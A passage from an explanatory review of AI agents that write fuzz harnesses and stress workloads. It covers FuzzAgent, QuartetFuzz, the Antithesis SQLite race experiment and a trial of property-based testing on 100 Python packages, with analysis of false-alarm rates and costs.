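The harness agent then has to turn that remedy into a legal sequence of calls. It works out how to create each object, which calls must share it, what order the calls come in and which code frees the memory. Lyu and colleagues picked functions at random and generated harnesses with and without this analysis. The average harness covered 4,585 branches with it and 2,248 without it.

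After a crash, another agent tries to determine whether the bug is in the harness or the library. A crash in libaom, a library for the AV1 video format, shows why the error report isn't enough to tell. The harness used one byte of input to select one of two image formats, I420 or I444. I420 stores color at reduced resolution, so each of its two color planes needs a quarter as much memory as the brightness plane. I444 stores everything at full resolution. The harness always allocated only enough memory for I420, so when the input selected I444, libaom read past the end of the buffer.

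AddressSanitizer reported the overflow several calls deep in the encoder. An earlier tool, PromeFuzz, gave a model this report and the documented rules for the encoding function. The harness had followed all of those rules, so the model concluded that libaom had a bug. But the harness had broken another rule, which appears in the description of the image formats.

FuzzAgent instead reproduces the crash in a debugger and reads the values in memory, such as the chosen format and the size of each buffer. It uses these values to help find the relevant rules, then marks each rule as satisfied, violated or unresolved. It collects more evidence while important rules remain unresolved. If the harness violated a rule, the agent sends it back for repair. Otherwise, it reports a possible bug.

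### The test on 20 libraries

Lyu and colleagues tested FuzzAgent on 20 C and C++ libraries with DeepSeek V3.2, running it on each library five times for 24 hours. It completed every run without human help. The model cost an average of $3.17 per library, not including the computers that ran the fuzzer. The other tools based on language models needed a person to set up each new library, which took between 5 and 12 hours on average.

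FuzzAgent reached 179,619 branches across 20 libraries, only 27% of the total. That was 45% more than the human-written harnesses on OSS-Fuzz and 73% more than PromptFuzz, the best of the four other automated systems. The 73% overstates the advantage because PromptFuzz couldn't run on four of the libraries and was counted as reaching no branches there. On the 15 libraries that every system could handle, FuzzAgent reached 48% more branches than PromptFuzz. On OpenSSL, however, the human-written harnesses reached about twice as many branches as FuzzAgent.

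Removing the coverage agent lowered FuzzAgent's coverage by about 18%. Coverage also depends partly on chance, since the model writes different harnesses each time. It varied by about 10% between independent sets of harnesses but by only 1% when the fuzzer reran the same set. Most earlier comparisons generated each tool's harnesses once, according to Lyu and colleagues, so small differences between tools may be due to chance.

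FuzzAgent also found 102 new bugs, 90 of which maintainers have acknowledged or fixed. The competing automated tools found ten in total, all of which FuzzAgent also found. The OSS-Fuzz harnesses found none, but many had been running for years and had probably already found most of what they could. Of the 102 bugs, 49 were in the video libraries libvpx and libaom, 13 were in the computer vision library OpenCV, and none were in curl or RE2.

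Seven of the 21 libaom bugs also occur when someone gives a suitable file or option to the library's own command-line tools. Those tools run without a harness, so a harness can't have caused these seven bugs.

### When the harness breaks a precondition

False crashes outnumbered real ones when Yang and colleagues tested HarnessAgent on 11 libraries. A model chose promising functions, and HarnessAgent wrote working harnesses for 1,854 of them. Fuzzing produced 15 crashes from real bugs and 43 false ones. All nine crashes in the network library libpcap were false, but four of the five in the braille translator liblouis were real. In a separate one-hour test on other functions, between 5% and 10% of the harnesses from each tool crashed, and errors in the harnesses caused all of those crashes.

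Some preconditions concern how an object is created. In the DNS server BIND 9, `dns_message_parse` expects a buffer that `isc_buffer_init` has prepared. In one trial, the model lacked information about that function and wrote its own, `create_buffer_mock`, which allocated the memory and filled in the fields directly. The harness failed to compile because one of the fields didn't exist. If the field names had been right, it could have compiled and passed the parser a buffer that no real program would create. HarnessAgent's check for fake functions wouldn't have caught this, since it looks only for copies of the function under test.

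Internal functions also have preconditions, and as in Python libraries, their callers often rule out invalid inputs. A harness that calls an internal function directly can therefore cause a crash that no user of the library would see. Some of the crashes that Yang and colleagues traced to the harness came from violating such preconditions.

HarnessAgent is especially prone to this problem because it targets any function in the library. It selected 276 functions in the image library libtiff, but Lyu and colleagues counted only 191 public ones, so at least 85 of the 276 must have been internal. Eleven of the 12 crashes in libtiff were false.

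### The Four Principles

Sheng and colleagues try to prevent false crashes by checking the harness before fuzzing begins. They propose four principles that a correct harness should satisfy:

| Principle | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Logic correctness | The harness has no bugs of its own | A harness for the text library HarfBuzz read the address of a pointer instead of the fuzzer's input |
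| API protocol compliance | It calls functions in a valid order, with valid objects and arguments | A harness for the graphics library Cairo called two PDF functions on an ordinary image, which caused an error that skipped the code under test |
| Security boundary respect | Public functions alone could cause any crash it finds | It passes an internal function a value that the public function would reject |
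| Entry point adequacy | The input reaches code where memory errors are possible | It tests a function that only writes to a log |

They also define the principles mathematically. For logic correctness, let T(b) be the sequence of library calls that the harness H makes on input b. Replaying T(b) means making the same calls with the same arguments in a fresh process, without the harness. The principle then requires, for every sequence of inputs b₁, …, bₙ:

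if no replay of T(b₁), …, T(bₙ) crashes, then running H on b₁, …, bₙ doesn't crash

For instance, a harness might leave a pointer to freed memory in a global variable and crash on the next input. If the library calls run without crashing on their own, the harness caused the crash.

Such a replay isn't always possible, because an argument may depend on the harness's own memory. Sheng and colleagues' tool, QuartetFuzz, therefore approximates the first two principles with 16 specific checks. For 12 of them, the agent can write inputs designed to break its own harness, and a sanitizer or debugger shows whether they did. The agent judges the other four mostly by reading the code. For the last two principles, the tool analyzes which functions call which and prioritizes public functions that lead quickly to risky memory operations.

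In a test on 100 functions, QuartetFuzz produced working harnesses for 96 and covered as much code as the human-written harnesses did. Without the inputs designed to break the harness, the number fell to 84. Sheng and colleagues also gave five models the principles as a written checklist, with a loop for repairing build errors but without most of the tools. The best model reached 79. As with Ephyra's generator checks, having a program test the agent's work seems to achieve more than instructions alone.

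### Human-written harnesses have the same faults

Sheng and colleagues used the first two principles to audit 586 existing harnesses from 70 OSS-Fuzz projects. They left out the other two because a library's own developers may have good reasons to test internal functions. The agent found 53 violations, and maintainers have confirmed 45 and fixed 35. The audit cost about $720.

The 53 violations amount to 9% of the harnesses. The true share may be higher, because the agent dropped a case if it couldn't write a repaired harness that covered at least as much code as the original in a 60-second run, and some of the dropped cases may have been real violations.

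Fourteen of the faulty harnesses produced false crashes, and others hid real bugs. An OpenSSL harness called functions in the wrong order. After the agent corrected it, the fuzzer found a read past the end of a buffer in code for the old DES cipher, a bug that had been there for more than 25 years. Repairing a harness for the HTML tool tidy-html5 also revealed a memory leak. Checking crashes after fuzzing can't find faults like these, because the broken harness never crashes.

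### What maintainers said

Sheng and colleagues wrote to 50 projects on OSS-Fuzz to ask whether their maintainers would work with them on harnesses and bug reports produced by AI, and 58% never replied. Another 24% were receptive and 10% refused outright; both figures appear to be percentages of all 50 projects.

The maintainers who replied worried mainly about trust. They had already received many reports from automated tools in which the sanitizer's output looked convincing but the harness was at fault. Most maintainers did not reply, which is harder to interpret because they may ignore such a message for many reasons.

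QuartetFuzz caused maintainers less of this trouble. Its harnesses initially produced 81 crashes across 23 projects. The agent attributed 44 to faulty harnesses, which it repaired, and Sheng and colleagues reported the other 37. Rerunning some harnesses with better seeds found five more bugs, bringing the total to 42 reports. Maintainers confirmed or fixed 29, rejected two and hadn't yet reviewed 11.

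Sheng and colleagues give a false alarm rate of 4.8%, but this counts the 11 unreviewed reports as real. Among the 31 reports that maintainers had judged, the rate was 6.5%. All 11 unreviewed reports went to projects that had no prior arrangement with the researchers, so the rate for unsolicited reports is less certain. In a follow-up on Google's Chromium browser and the libraries it uses, 472 harnesses led to 30 reports, of which 16 have been acknowledged so far, according to the same group's blog, FuzzingBrain (2026).

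### How well does crash validation work?

FuzzAgent's validation removes most false crashes but not all. Its harnesses produced 1,098 crash reports. The system removed duplicates and crashes it attributed to the harness, which left 128 possible bugs. Lyu and colleagues checked these and found that 102 were real, a validity rate of 80%. In the same test, the rate was 6% for PromptFuzz and under 1% for PromeFuzz and ProteusFuzz.

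These false alarm rates for PromeFuzz and PromptFuzz are much higher than the 10% and 14% their developers reported. Lyu and other members of the FuzzAgent team also developed PromptFuzz, so bias against a rival is unlikely to explain the gap for that tool. Longer fuzzing may explain part of it, because PromptFuzz screens out bad harnesses with short runs, and some mistakes show up only after hours of fuzzing. False alarm rates, including FuzzAgent's 20%, may therefore change with the libraries tested and the length of the run.

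The 26 false alarms that got past FuzzAgent had several causes:

| Cause | False alarms |
|---|---|
| The agent didn't find the relevant rule in the documentation | 12 |
| The agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion | 8 |
| Maintainers considered the behavior normal under an unwritten rule | 3 |
| Maintainers considered the problem outside the scope of the current release | 2 |
| The harness misused the library and the researchers missed it | 1 |

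Better models should help with the first 20. When Lyu and colleagues gave those cases to a newer model, GLM-5.2, it correctly attributed 14 of them to the harness. However, they tested it only on false alarms, so a model that was simply more likely to attribute any crash to the harness would also have done well. Such a model would also dismiss real bugs.

The same uncertainty applies to FuzzAgent as a whole. Lyu and colleagues checked the 128 crashes it kept but don't report checking those it attributed to the harness, so the number of real bugs it discarded is unknown. It did keep all ten bugs that the rival tools found, which is mildly reassuring.

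Unwritten rules are a different problem because the agent can't look them up. FuzzAgent once reported that libvpx ran out of memory on a very large video frame. The maintainers closed the report because the format allows frames of up to 65,536 by 65,536 pixels, and they expect such frames to need a lot of memory. Lyu and colleagues suggest recording decisions like this one for each library and giving them to the agent. Until then, they recommend that a person check every crash before reporting it.

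## How do agents write stress workloads, and what does the SQLite case show?

A stress workload drives a whole running system, which may consist of several servers, whereas a fuzz harness calls one library inside one process. Someone therefore has to package the system and start it in a test environment before the workload can run. Coding agents can now do this setup and write the workload. In one experiment, an agent's workload triggered a 16-year-old bug in the database SQLite within 15 minutes, but the agent knew about the bug beforehand, so the result is hard to interpret.

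### Preparing a system for testing

Antithesis, the company behind Hegel, sells a platform that runs software on a simulated machine while injecting faults. New users found it hard to set up. Carl Sverre, who now works at Antithesis, tried it in 2025 without help from the company's engineers and compared the experience to "crawling over broken glass". Customers also had trouble deciding what to test, as the Jane Street developers did.

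In March, Antithesis (2026) published three skills that let a coding agent do most of this work:

1. In the research step, the agent reads the codebase and describes the system's architecture, stored data and concurrency, along with the areas most likely to fail. It then lists properties in order of priority and works out the smallest set of containers (packaged programs) that can test them.
2. In the setup step, it packages the system to run on the platform and adds at least one assertion, so that a first test can start.
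3. In the workload step, it writes the client programs and the assertions for the listed properties.

In a later version, the research step also produces an evidence file for each property, which records the reasoning and the relevant code paths. Antithesis recommends reviewing the agent's files after each step and starting the next step in a fresh session.

The workload skill, whose text appears on skills.sh, tells the agent to implement one property at a time, because the quality of its work drops as its context fills up. The agent compares the existing assertions with the evidence files, recommends a property to work on and waits for the user to agree. It then chooses among several kinds of assertion:

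| Assertion | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `Always` | The condition holds every time | A confirmed write is still in the database |
| `Sometimes` | The condition holds at least once during testing | A server failed while a write was in progress |
| `Reachable` | Some run reaches this line of code | The recovery code finished |
| `Unreachable` | No run reaches this line of code | The code found two leaders at once |

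`Sometimes` and `Reachable` guard against vacuous tests. If no server ever fails during a write, a check for lost writes will pass without having tested the dangerous case. A failed `Sometimes` assertion reveals this.

The agent also decides when each check runs. For example, a script whose name starts with `eventually_` can check whether the system recovers after the faults stop. A database that rejects writes while its network is down may be working correctly, but it should accept them again when the network returns.

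Some assertions belong inside the system under test. Antithesis says these can guide the platform's search toward rare or timing-sensitive states better than assertions in the client programs can. Before finishing, the agent should have a second agent with a fresh context review the work against a checklist.

### The rqlite demonstration

Antithesis demonstrated the skills on rqlite, a distributed database built on SQLite and Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of the same data on several servers in agreement. The agent produced the research notes, the containers and a working set of client programs. Sverre would have built the test programs differently, but the agent's method worked.

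The demonstration doesn't seem to have found any bugs. Antithesis reports none, and neither does rqlite's author, O'Toole, in *Antithesis chooses rqlite to demonstrate AI-assisted testing*. He says rqlite's clean code and existing tests made it easy for the agent to identify properties that should always hold. Antithesis doesn't say how long it tested rqlite, so the lack of reported bugs is weak evidence about both the database and the workload. The demonstration mainly shows that an agent can get a distributed system running on the platform.

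rqlite relies on a library called HashiCorp Raft for its copy of the protocol, as O'Toole explains elsewhere. Four months after the demonstration, Antithesis reported three bugs in that library, which it had found with a much simpler workload.

### What the platform does itself

The platform runs the whole system, including its operating system and network, on a deterministic simulated machine, so engineers can replay any failure exactly. During a run, it injects faults such as network partitions, container restarts, full disks and paused processes (dergoegge, 2026, *Antithesis Testing for Bitcoin Core*).

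The platform also guides its search somewhat like a coverage-guided fuzzer, but it can return to an earlier state of the entire system instead of only reusing an earlier input. According to Jane Street's *Getting from tested to battle tested*, this helps because once a run reaches a rare state, the platform can rewind to it and try many different actions from there.

This can save a lot of work. Suppose a bug requires two rare events in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Independent runs would hit both about once in a million tries. A search that detected the first event and continued from there would need about 1,000 tries for each event, or 2,000 in total. Real searches save less because they can't always identify which states are worth returning to. Assertions inside the system help by marking such states.

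Before agents wrote workloads, several companies had used the Antithesis platform with tests written by people. Jesse (2025), in *Jesse's Notes from the Antithesis BugBash Conference*, describes evaluating it for the database company MongoDB in 2020. MongoDB had several very rare bugs in the code that copies data between servers. One had appeared only once in many years of stress testing, over tens of thousands of hours of computing. Antithesis found these bugs reliably in about 24 hours.

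The two durations may not be directly comparable because the platform runs on many processor cores at once, so 24 hours could represent far more computing time. MongoDB also already knew the bugs existed. Still, its own tests rarely triggered them, so the improvement was probably large.

Other customers had similar experiences. Developers of the distributed data store etcd, who had compared their earlier random testing to throwing darts blindfolded, ran their existing robustness tests on the platform. Cockroach Labs used the platform to reproduce a "one-in-a-million" bug in its database almost every time, but finding the cause still took additional tracing, many reruns and a lot of log reading.

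### A simple workload for Raft

Antithesis tests Raft libraries with a workload called Chain of Blocks. Three servers receive commands made of random bytes. Each server keeps a running hash, a short number that depends on all the commands it has applied and their order. After applying the same number of commands, all three servers should have the same hash.

Lim reports in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* that this test revealed bugs in every Raft library Antithesis tried. Network faults alone were enough to make the servers' data diverge. The most serious bug in HashiCorp Raft involves the term, a number that increases with each election of a new leader. The library handles most messages one at a time on a main thread, but to save time it handles heartbeats, the short messages that show a leader is still active, on a separate thread.

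Suppose an old leader is about to record a command when a heartbeat arrives from a new leader. The heartbeat thread raises the old leader's term while the main thread is still working. The old leader then labels its command with the new term, as if the new leader had issued it. Some servers apply this command, while others apply a different command that the new leader issued.

The other two bugs can leave a server or the whole cluster stuck until someone intervenes. Antithesis caught them with `eventually_` checks, which ran after the network had recovered.

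Marco Primi, an engineer at Antithesis, says in the same post that a junior engineer could write Chain of Blocks in an afternoon, or Claude could write it cheaply, but he doesn't say that an agent wrote the version Antithesis used. So the result is evidence for the platform and simple workloads, not for agents. It also shows that a workload can find serious bugs even if its author doesn't know where they are.

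### How SQLite can lose a page

SQLite stores a database in a single file, divided into blocks called pages. In write-ahead logging mode, which users have to turn on, it appends changed pages to a second file, the log, instead of writing them directly to the database file, so other connections can keep reading the database while it writes. A checkpoint later copies the pages from the log into the database file. By default, SQLite starts a checkpoint when the log reaches 1,000 pages, or about 4 MB.

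Once a checkpoint has copied the entire log and no connection is reading from it, the next writer resets the log and overwrites it from the beginning. This keeps the log from growing forever. SQLite coordinates the work through a header in shared memory, which holds the log's length and the number of pages that checkpoints have copied.

The bug is a race between a checkpoint and a writer. When a checkpoint starts, it makes a private copy of the log's length. It then compares that length with the number of copied pages, which it reads from shared memory. If a writer resets the log between these two steps, the checkpoint compares an old length with a new count.

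Manino and Carretero, in *Hunting a 16-year-old SQLite bug with TLA+*, reproduced the race in a small model of SQLite. TLA+ is a language for describing a system's possible states and steps. A program called a model checker searches them for a violation of a given property, which here was that no page goes missing. The checker found a failing sequence of 20 states, condensed in the table below. Each number in the log and database columns stands for one page of new data.

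| Event | Log | Log length | Pages counted as copied | Database file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A writer adds pages 1 and 2 | 1, 2 | 2 | 0 | Empty |
| A checkpoint copies both | 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 1, 2 |
| Another checkpoint starts and saves the length, 2 | 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 1, 2 |
| A writer resets the log and adds page 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1, 2 |
| The waiting checkpoint copies page 3 but sets the count to its saved length, 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
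| A writer adds page 4 | 3, 4 | 2 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| A writer resets the log and adds page 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| A later checkpoint copies page 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |

The waiting checkpoint should have set the count to 1, because the log held only one page. When page 4 is added to the log, the count of 2 wrongly indicates that a checkpoint has already copied both pages. The next writer therefore overwrites page 4 in the log, so that page never reaches the database file.

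SQLite's documentation describes a slightly different ending, in which later writes make the log longer than the false count and the next checkpoint skips the pages that the count covers. In both cases, SQLite loses a write it had confirmed. The database file can also become corrupt, because other pages, such as index pages, may still refer to the missing data.

The fix adds one check. SQLite changes a stored value, the salt, each time it resets the log. A checkpoint now copies nothing if the current salt differs from the one it saved at the start. When Manino and Carretero added this check to their model, the model checker found no more lost pages. They also found that dqlite, the distributed database they work on, never had the problem, because it blocks all writes during a checkpoint.

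### Tailscale's 19 corruptions

The bug had probably existed since SQLite introduced write-ahead logging in July 2010. It affects only databases with at least two connections that write or run checkpoints at the same instant. SQLite's developers could never trigger it under normal conditions, so to test their fix they added code that makes a write happen at the moment that triggers the bug.

The race did occur at Tailscale, whose software connects devices into private networks. Tailscale's *How we tracked down a 16-year-old SQLite bug* (2026) describes 19 database corruptions over six months, starting in August 2025. After each, engineers had to stop the affected part of the service and repair or restore its database, which initially took more than an hour.

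The engineers found no pattern in the incidents and couldn't reproduce them. They reviewed their own code, hired SQLite's developers to help and ruled out one theory after another. Two clues pointed toward the checkpoints. A record of all transactions showed that some confirmed writes had become invisible to later transactions. SQLite also sometimes reported copying more pages than the log contained, which fits the false count in the table above.

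SQLite's developers then wrote a tool that records every change to the files, and Tailscale installed it on its live servers. The records from the next corruption revealed the race. Tailscale was especially likely to encounter the race because it ran its own checkpoints very frequently to make fast backups.

The first release with the fix, version 3.52.0, also changed how SQLite rounds some numbers. Stored indexes no longer matched newly computed values, so Tailscale's monitoring falsely reported corruption in 13 databases. SQLite's developers withdrew that release and issued version 3.51.3, which contained only the fix for the race.

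Tailscale then added a warning for when a write and a checkpoint collided in the dangerous way. The warning appeared two months later, confirming that the conditions for the race do arise on Tailscale's servers. The company had seen no further database incidents when it published its account in August 2026.

### An agent triggers the race

On the same day, Antithesis published Sverre's account of an experiment with the bug. He had used his phone on a road trip to ask Claude to set up SQLite 3.51.2, the faulty version, on Antithesis's platform and add assertions to SQLite's code. He then asked for a simple workload that would exercise writes and checkpoints.

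The resulting workload runs writes and checkpoints at the same time. Its assertions would suit almost any database, such as that no confirmed write disappears and that the database passes SQLite's own integrity check. Antithesis hit the bug 15 minutes into the first run. Sverre then ran the same workload and assertions on version 3.51.3 and found no failures. The whole exercise took him "like an hour", according to Antithesis.

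A race that SQLite's developers couldn't reproduce took only 15 minutes to find, probably in part because the platform controls the order in which threads run. *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, a 2010 paper that a MongoDB engineer summarizes in *How Long Must I Test*, shows how much controlling that order can help. Its algorithm gives each thread a random priority and always runs the highest-priority thread that can continue. At a few random points, it lowers the priority of the running thread.

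Suppose a program has n threads that execute k steps in total, and a bug appears whenever d particular ordering constraints hold. A single run of the algorithm then finds the bug with a probability of at least

1 / (n × k^(d−1))

With two threads, 1,000 steps and two constraints, the formula gives 1 in 2,000. There are far more possible orders, roughly 2^1,000, but most of the differences between them don't affect the bug. The SQLite race needs at least two constraints, because the writer must reset the log after the checkpoint saves the length and before the checkpoint reads the count. The formula shows that a bug can be very rare in normal use and still be fairly easy to find, but it doesn't predict Antithesis's speed, because Antithesis has its own search method.

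### How much does the clean run prove?

The clean run on version 3.51.3 is evidence that the fix works. It also helps rule out a false alarm, since a faulty workload would probably have failed on both versions. But a rare bug can stay hidden by chance.

Suppose the platform triggers the bug at a constant average rate of once every 15 minutes. The probability that a version with the bug runs for T minutes without a failure is

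e^(−T/15)

This is 37% after 15 minutes and about 5% after 45. Sverre doesn't say how long the clean run lasted, but it was probably 45 minutes at most if the whole exercise took about an hour, including the 15 minutes before the first failure.

The 5% is too optimistic, however, because the rate comes from a single failure. Sverre may have been lucky on the first run, in which case the true rate is lower. To allow for this, imagine running the faulty version twice, with an unknown failure rate r. The first failure takes x minutes, and we want the probability that the second takes more than c times as long. Averaging over all possible values of x gives

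∫ r e^(−rx) × e^(−crx) dx = 1 / (1 + c)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. The unknown rate cancels out. Since 45 minutes is three times 15, c is 3 and the probability is 25%, not 5%. Getting it down to 5% would take a clean run of 285 minutes, or almost five hours.

| Length of clean run | Chance if the rate is exactly one per 15 minutes | Chance if the rate is unknown |
|---|---|---|
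| 15 minutes | 37% | 50% |
| 45 minutes | 5% | 25% |
| 2 hours | 0.03% | 11% |
| 4 hours 45 minutes | Under 0.001% | 5% |

Antithesis makes a similar correction in its reports. In its example, a bug appears once in about 195 hours of processor time. If the bug's rate were fixed at that value, the chance of missing it in another 200 hours would be 36%, but Antithesis gives 49%, which matches the formula above. It counts processor time instead of clock time because the search runs on many cores. This doesn't affect the SQLite estimate if both runs used the same number of cores.

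Both calculations assume that failures occur at a constant average rate, which is only roughly true of a guided search. A long period without failures can be misleading. Tailscale averaged about one corruption every ten days, but it once went six weeks without one while the bug was still there.

The developers' special test, the TLA+ model and Tailscale's later experience all support the fix, so the case for it doesn't depend on Sverre's clean run.

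### Was the workload a hint?

Sverre's account doesn't include his prompt, and readers asked how much information the agent had. He replied that it had information about the bug and about his goal of seeing whether Antithesis could reproduce it. He had asked the agent to exercise SQLite's write and checkpoint code from several processes.

Sverre argued that the workload was generic, with nothing specific to the bug, and that Antithesis tests other databases with write-ahead logs in the same way. He also argued that even a quick reading of the code suggests that bugs are most likely in the write-ahead log.

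Critics answered that the choice of subsystem was itself the hint. Tailscale had spent much of its effort working out whether the fault lay in SQLite, in its own code or in the operating system, and Sverre's agent could skip that work. Frequent checkpoints are also unusual, and they were why Tailscale hit the bug so often. One critic asked why Antithesis hadn't found the bug years earlier if its location was so obvious. Sverre said that testing costs money and until recently took a lot of human work, and that he hadn't expected such a bug in software as well tested as SQLite.

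Some evidence supports Sverre's view. SQLite's documentation lists reading, writing and checkpointing as the three basic operations in this mode. An agent following the research skill would look for concurrent operations, so it might well have included checkpoints. Chain of Blocks also shows that generic workloads can find unknown bugs.

But Sverre's prompt directed the agent to the code that contained the bug. Without that hint, an agent would have had to decide on its own to turn on write-ahead logging, open the database from several processes and run checkpoints far more often than SQLite does by default to find the bug. It could just as reasonably have tested queries, indexes or recovery after a crash.

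The assertions could also have contained a hint about the bug. Sverre describes them as standard, but the agent placed some of them inside SQLite, where they can guide the search. An agent that knows about a race can put assertions near it without writing anything that looks specific to the bug. Running the same workload without the assertions inside SQLite would show whether they made a difference.

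The experiment therefore shows only that Antithesis's search can trigger the race under a workload of concurrent writes and checkpoints. It doesn't show that an agent would have written that workload without access to the bug report. It also doesn't show how much Antithesis contributed, because Sverre reports no run of the same workload on an ordinary computer. SQLite's developers never reproduced the race in normal testing, but they may not have run checkpoints as often as this workload does.

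New bugs would be more convincing, since nobody could have told the agent where to look. When the experiment became public, Sverre said Antithesis had begun testing Git and the database DuckDB and was checking some initial findings on Git. He was also extending the SQLite tests to more of its code. No post title on Antithesis's blog up to 29 November 2026 mentions Git, DuckDB or another SQLite bug, though the company may have reported findings directly to the projects.

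## What did the first large trial, on 100 Python packages, find?

In 2025, Maaz and colleagues ran Agentic-PBT on 100 Python packages without telling it about any bugs, although the model's training data may have described some of them. The agent wrote 984 bug reports. In a reviewed sample, slightly more than half described real bugs, and about a third described bugs worth reporting. The agent used Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have long since overtaken, so these figures don't measure what agents can do now.

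### The packages and the runs

Maaz and colleagues chose 15 packages from Python's standard library, such as `json` and `datetime`, and 15 well-known ones, such as NumPy, pandas and Django, from PyPI, the public repository of Python packages. They drew the other 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI. They tested each package's main module and every submodule one level below it, 933 modules in total.

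The agent could read the package's source code, run Python and use the internet. An average run took just under nine minutes and cost $5.87. In total, the runs cost $5,474 and took 137 hours, but up to 20 ran at once, so the trial could have finished in about seven hours.

The agent reported at least one bug in 786 of the modules (84%). That is a lot for widely used software, and the prompt may be partly responsible. It ends with the statement that one real bug is worth more than 100 passing tests, which gives the agent little reason to conclude that a module is fine.

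### How many reports were real bugs?

Properly checking all 984 reports would have required knowledge of each of the 100 packages, so Maaz and colleagues checked a sample. They had Opus 4.1 score every report against a rubric designed to remove clear false alarms, then drew 50 at random from the top 80%. Two of the researchers independently judged whether each sampled report described a valid bug and, if so, whether they would reasonably report it to the maintainers. They discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

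They judged 28 of the 50 reports (56%) to be valid, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 70%. Only 16 (32%) were also worth reporting, with an interval of 19% to 45%. The other 12 valid reports described bugs too minor to bother a maintainer with.

Before the discussion, the two reviewers had often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was only 0.31. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

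κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of reports on which they agreed and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Maaz and colleagues don't give the raw agreement, but it can be estimated. If each reviewer called 56% of the reports valid, they would agree by chance on 0.56² + 0.44², or 51%. A kappa of 0.31 then implies that they agreed on about 66% of the 50 reports and disagreed on about 17. If the kappa refers to whether a bug was worth reporting, the estimate is about 15 disagreements.

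Every report comes with a short script that reproduces the behavior, so the reviewers probably agreed in most cases about what the program did. They had to judge whether that behavior was a bug, meaning a departure from what the software is supposed to do. For many functions, nobody has written down the intended behavior in enough detail to settle unusual cases, so two testing experts can look at the same output and disagree.

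The confidence interval therefore understates the uncertainty in the 56% validity rate, because it accounts only for which 50 reports happened to be sampled. If about 17 reports were in dispute, the rate could have been anywhere from about 39% to 73%, depending on how the reviewers settled them. Neither reviewer spoke for the packages' maintainers, who might have settled them differently.

Maaz and colleagues say their agent does better than the method of Vikram and colleagues, in which only about 41% of the tests ran and passed. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 56%, because the 56% counts bug reports, all of which came from failing tests.

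### What a bug cost

The 984 reports cost $5,474, or $5.56 each. If 56% of reports are valid and 32% describe bugs worth reporting, the cost is $9.93 per valid bug and about $17 per bug worth reporting.

These figures apply the sample's rates to all 984 reports, which is probably optimistic because the sample excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of reports, and those are likely to contain more false alarms. If none of them were valid, the overall validity rate would be 0.8 × 56%, or 45%. The trial would then have found about 440 valid bugs instead of 550. Each valid bug would have cost $12, and each bug worth reporting about $22. The 984 reports may also include some bugs more than once, because a package's main module often exposes functions that belong to its submodules.

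Maaz and colleagues call $9.93 an upper bound on the real-world cost, because developers who know their code can point the agent at the parts most worth testing. That seems right for the cost of the model, but the figure leaves out the cost of reading the reports, which is probably larger. In a later phase of the project, expert review averaged one hour per bug. At that pace, reviewing every report would take about three hours for each bug worth reporting. At $50 an hour, that would add more than $150 to the $17 model cost.

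### Ranking the reports

One way to save reviewing time is to read only the most promising reports. Maaz and colleagues used what they had learned from the first review to write a second rubric, which scores each report out of 15. Opus 4.1 applied it to all 984 reports and gave 21 of them full marks. Maaz and colleagues then reviewed those 21 themselves:

| Judgment | Sample of 50 | 21 top-scoring reports |
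|---|---|---|
| Valid | 28 (56%) | 18 (86%) |
| Valid and worth reporting | 16 (32%) | 17 (81%) |

The ranking helped most in separating important bugs from minor ones. In the sample, 16 of the 28 valid bugs were worth reporting, compared with 17 of the 18 valid bugs in the top group.

The top group is small, so its true validity rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 95%. The reviewers also knew that these reports had full marks, which may have made them more lenient. Still, the difference in the share worth reporting is probably too large to be due to chance.

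If a quarter to a third of all the reports were worth sending to maintainers, there were roughly 250 to 315 such bugs. The top group contained 17, so someone who read only that group would miss more than 90% of them. A maintainer with a single package could reasonably read every report, since the average package had about ten.

### The second phase

In a January 2026 post, Maaz and colleagues described a second phase that used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran the agent several times on each of ten important packages. A separate agent then read each report and the relevant code to judge whether the bug was real and how severe it was. This check was more thorough than scoring the report against a rubric.

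People reviewed only the highest-priority bugs. Maaz and colleagues paid three experts to check them and discarded any bug that even one expert was unsure of. They then checked the remaining bugs themselves and filed reports only for those they were also confident about.

This process should produce very few false alarms, but it probably also discards many real bugs. If each expert independently recognized a real bug 80% of the time, all three would accept only 51% (0.8³) of the real bugs. Even 80% may be too high, given how often the first two reviewers disagreed.

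The post gives no validity rate for the second phase, so it doesn't show whether the newer model or the additional checks improved on the first phase's rate. Maaz and colleagues wrote that they had filed several reports and would file many more over the following weeks, but they describe only five, all from the first phase. They published all of the agent's reports, including those they had judged invalid, so that maintainers could look through them.

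Neither phase could show how many bugs the agent missed, because nobody knows how many the packages contain. Later studies have gone further. Jing and colleagues, for example, tested agents on 100 problems with bugs that the researchers already knew about.

### Five reports to maintainers

Maaz and colleagues picked five particularly interesting reports from the first phase and took them to the packages' maintainers. The results include the judgment of people who know the code, but they don't show how often the agent's reports are valid, because the five were hand-picked.

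| Package | Property | Defect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy | Samples from the Wald distribution are never negative | Rounding errors produce negative samples | Maintainers merged a fix |
| AWS Lambda Powertools | Merging the chunks of a dictionary restores the original | `slice_dictionary` returns the first chunk every time | Maintainers merged a fix |
| AWS CloudFormation's command-line tools | Different inputs have different hashes | `item_hash` gives every list the same hash | Researchers submitted a patch; no reply reported |
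| tokenizers | Color codes follow the HSL format | The closing parenthesis is missing | Maintainers merged a fix |
| dateutil | Easter falls on a Sunday | None | Maintainers said the behavior was intended |

The NumPy bug was the hardest of these to find. When given a mean of 100 million, the function returned some negative numbers among 1,000 samples. The cause was catastrophic cancellation, which happens when a program subtracts two large, nearly equal numbers. Ordinary floating-point numbers hold about 16 significant digits, so around 10^16 they can represent only even integers. If the true difference between two numbers of that size is 0.5, the computed difference may be 0, 2 or −2.

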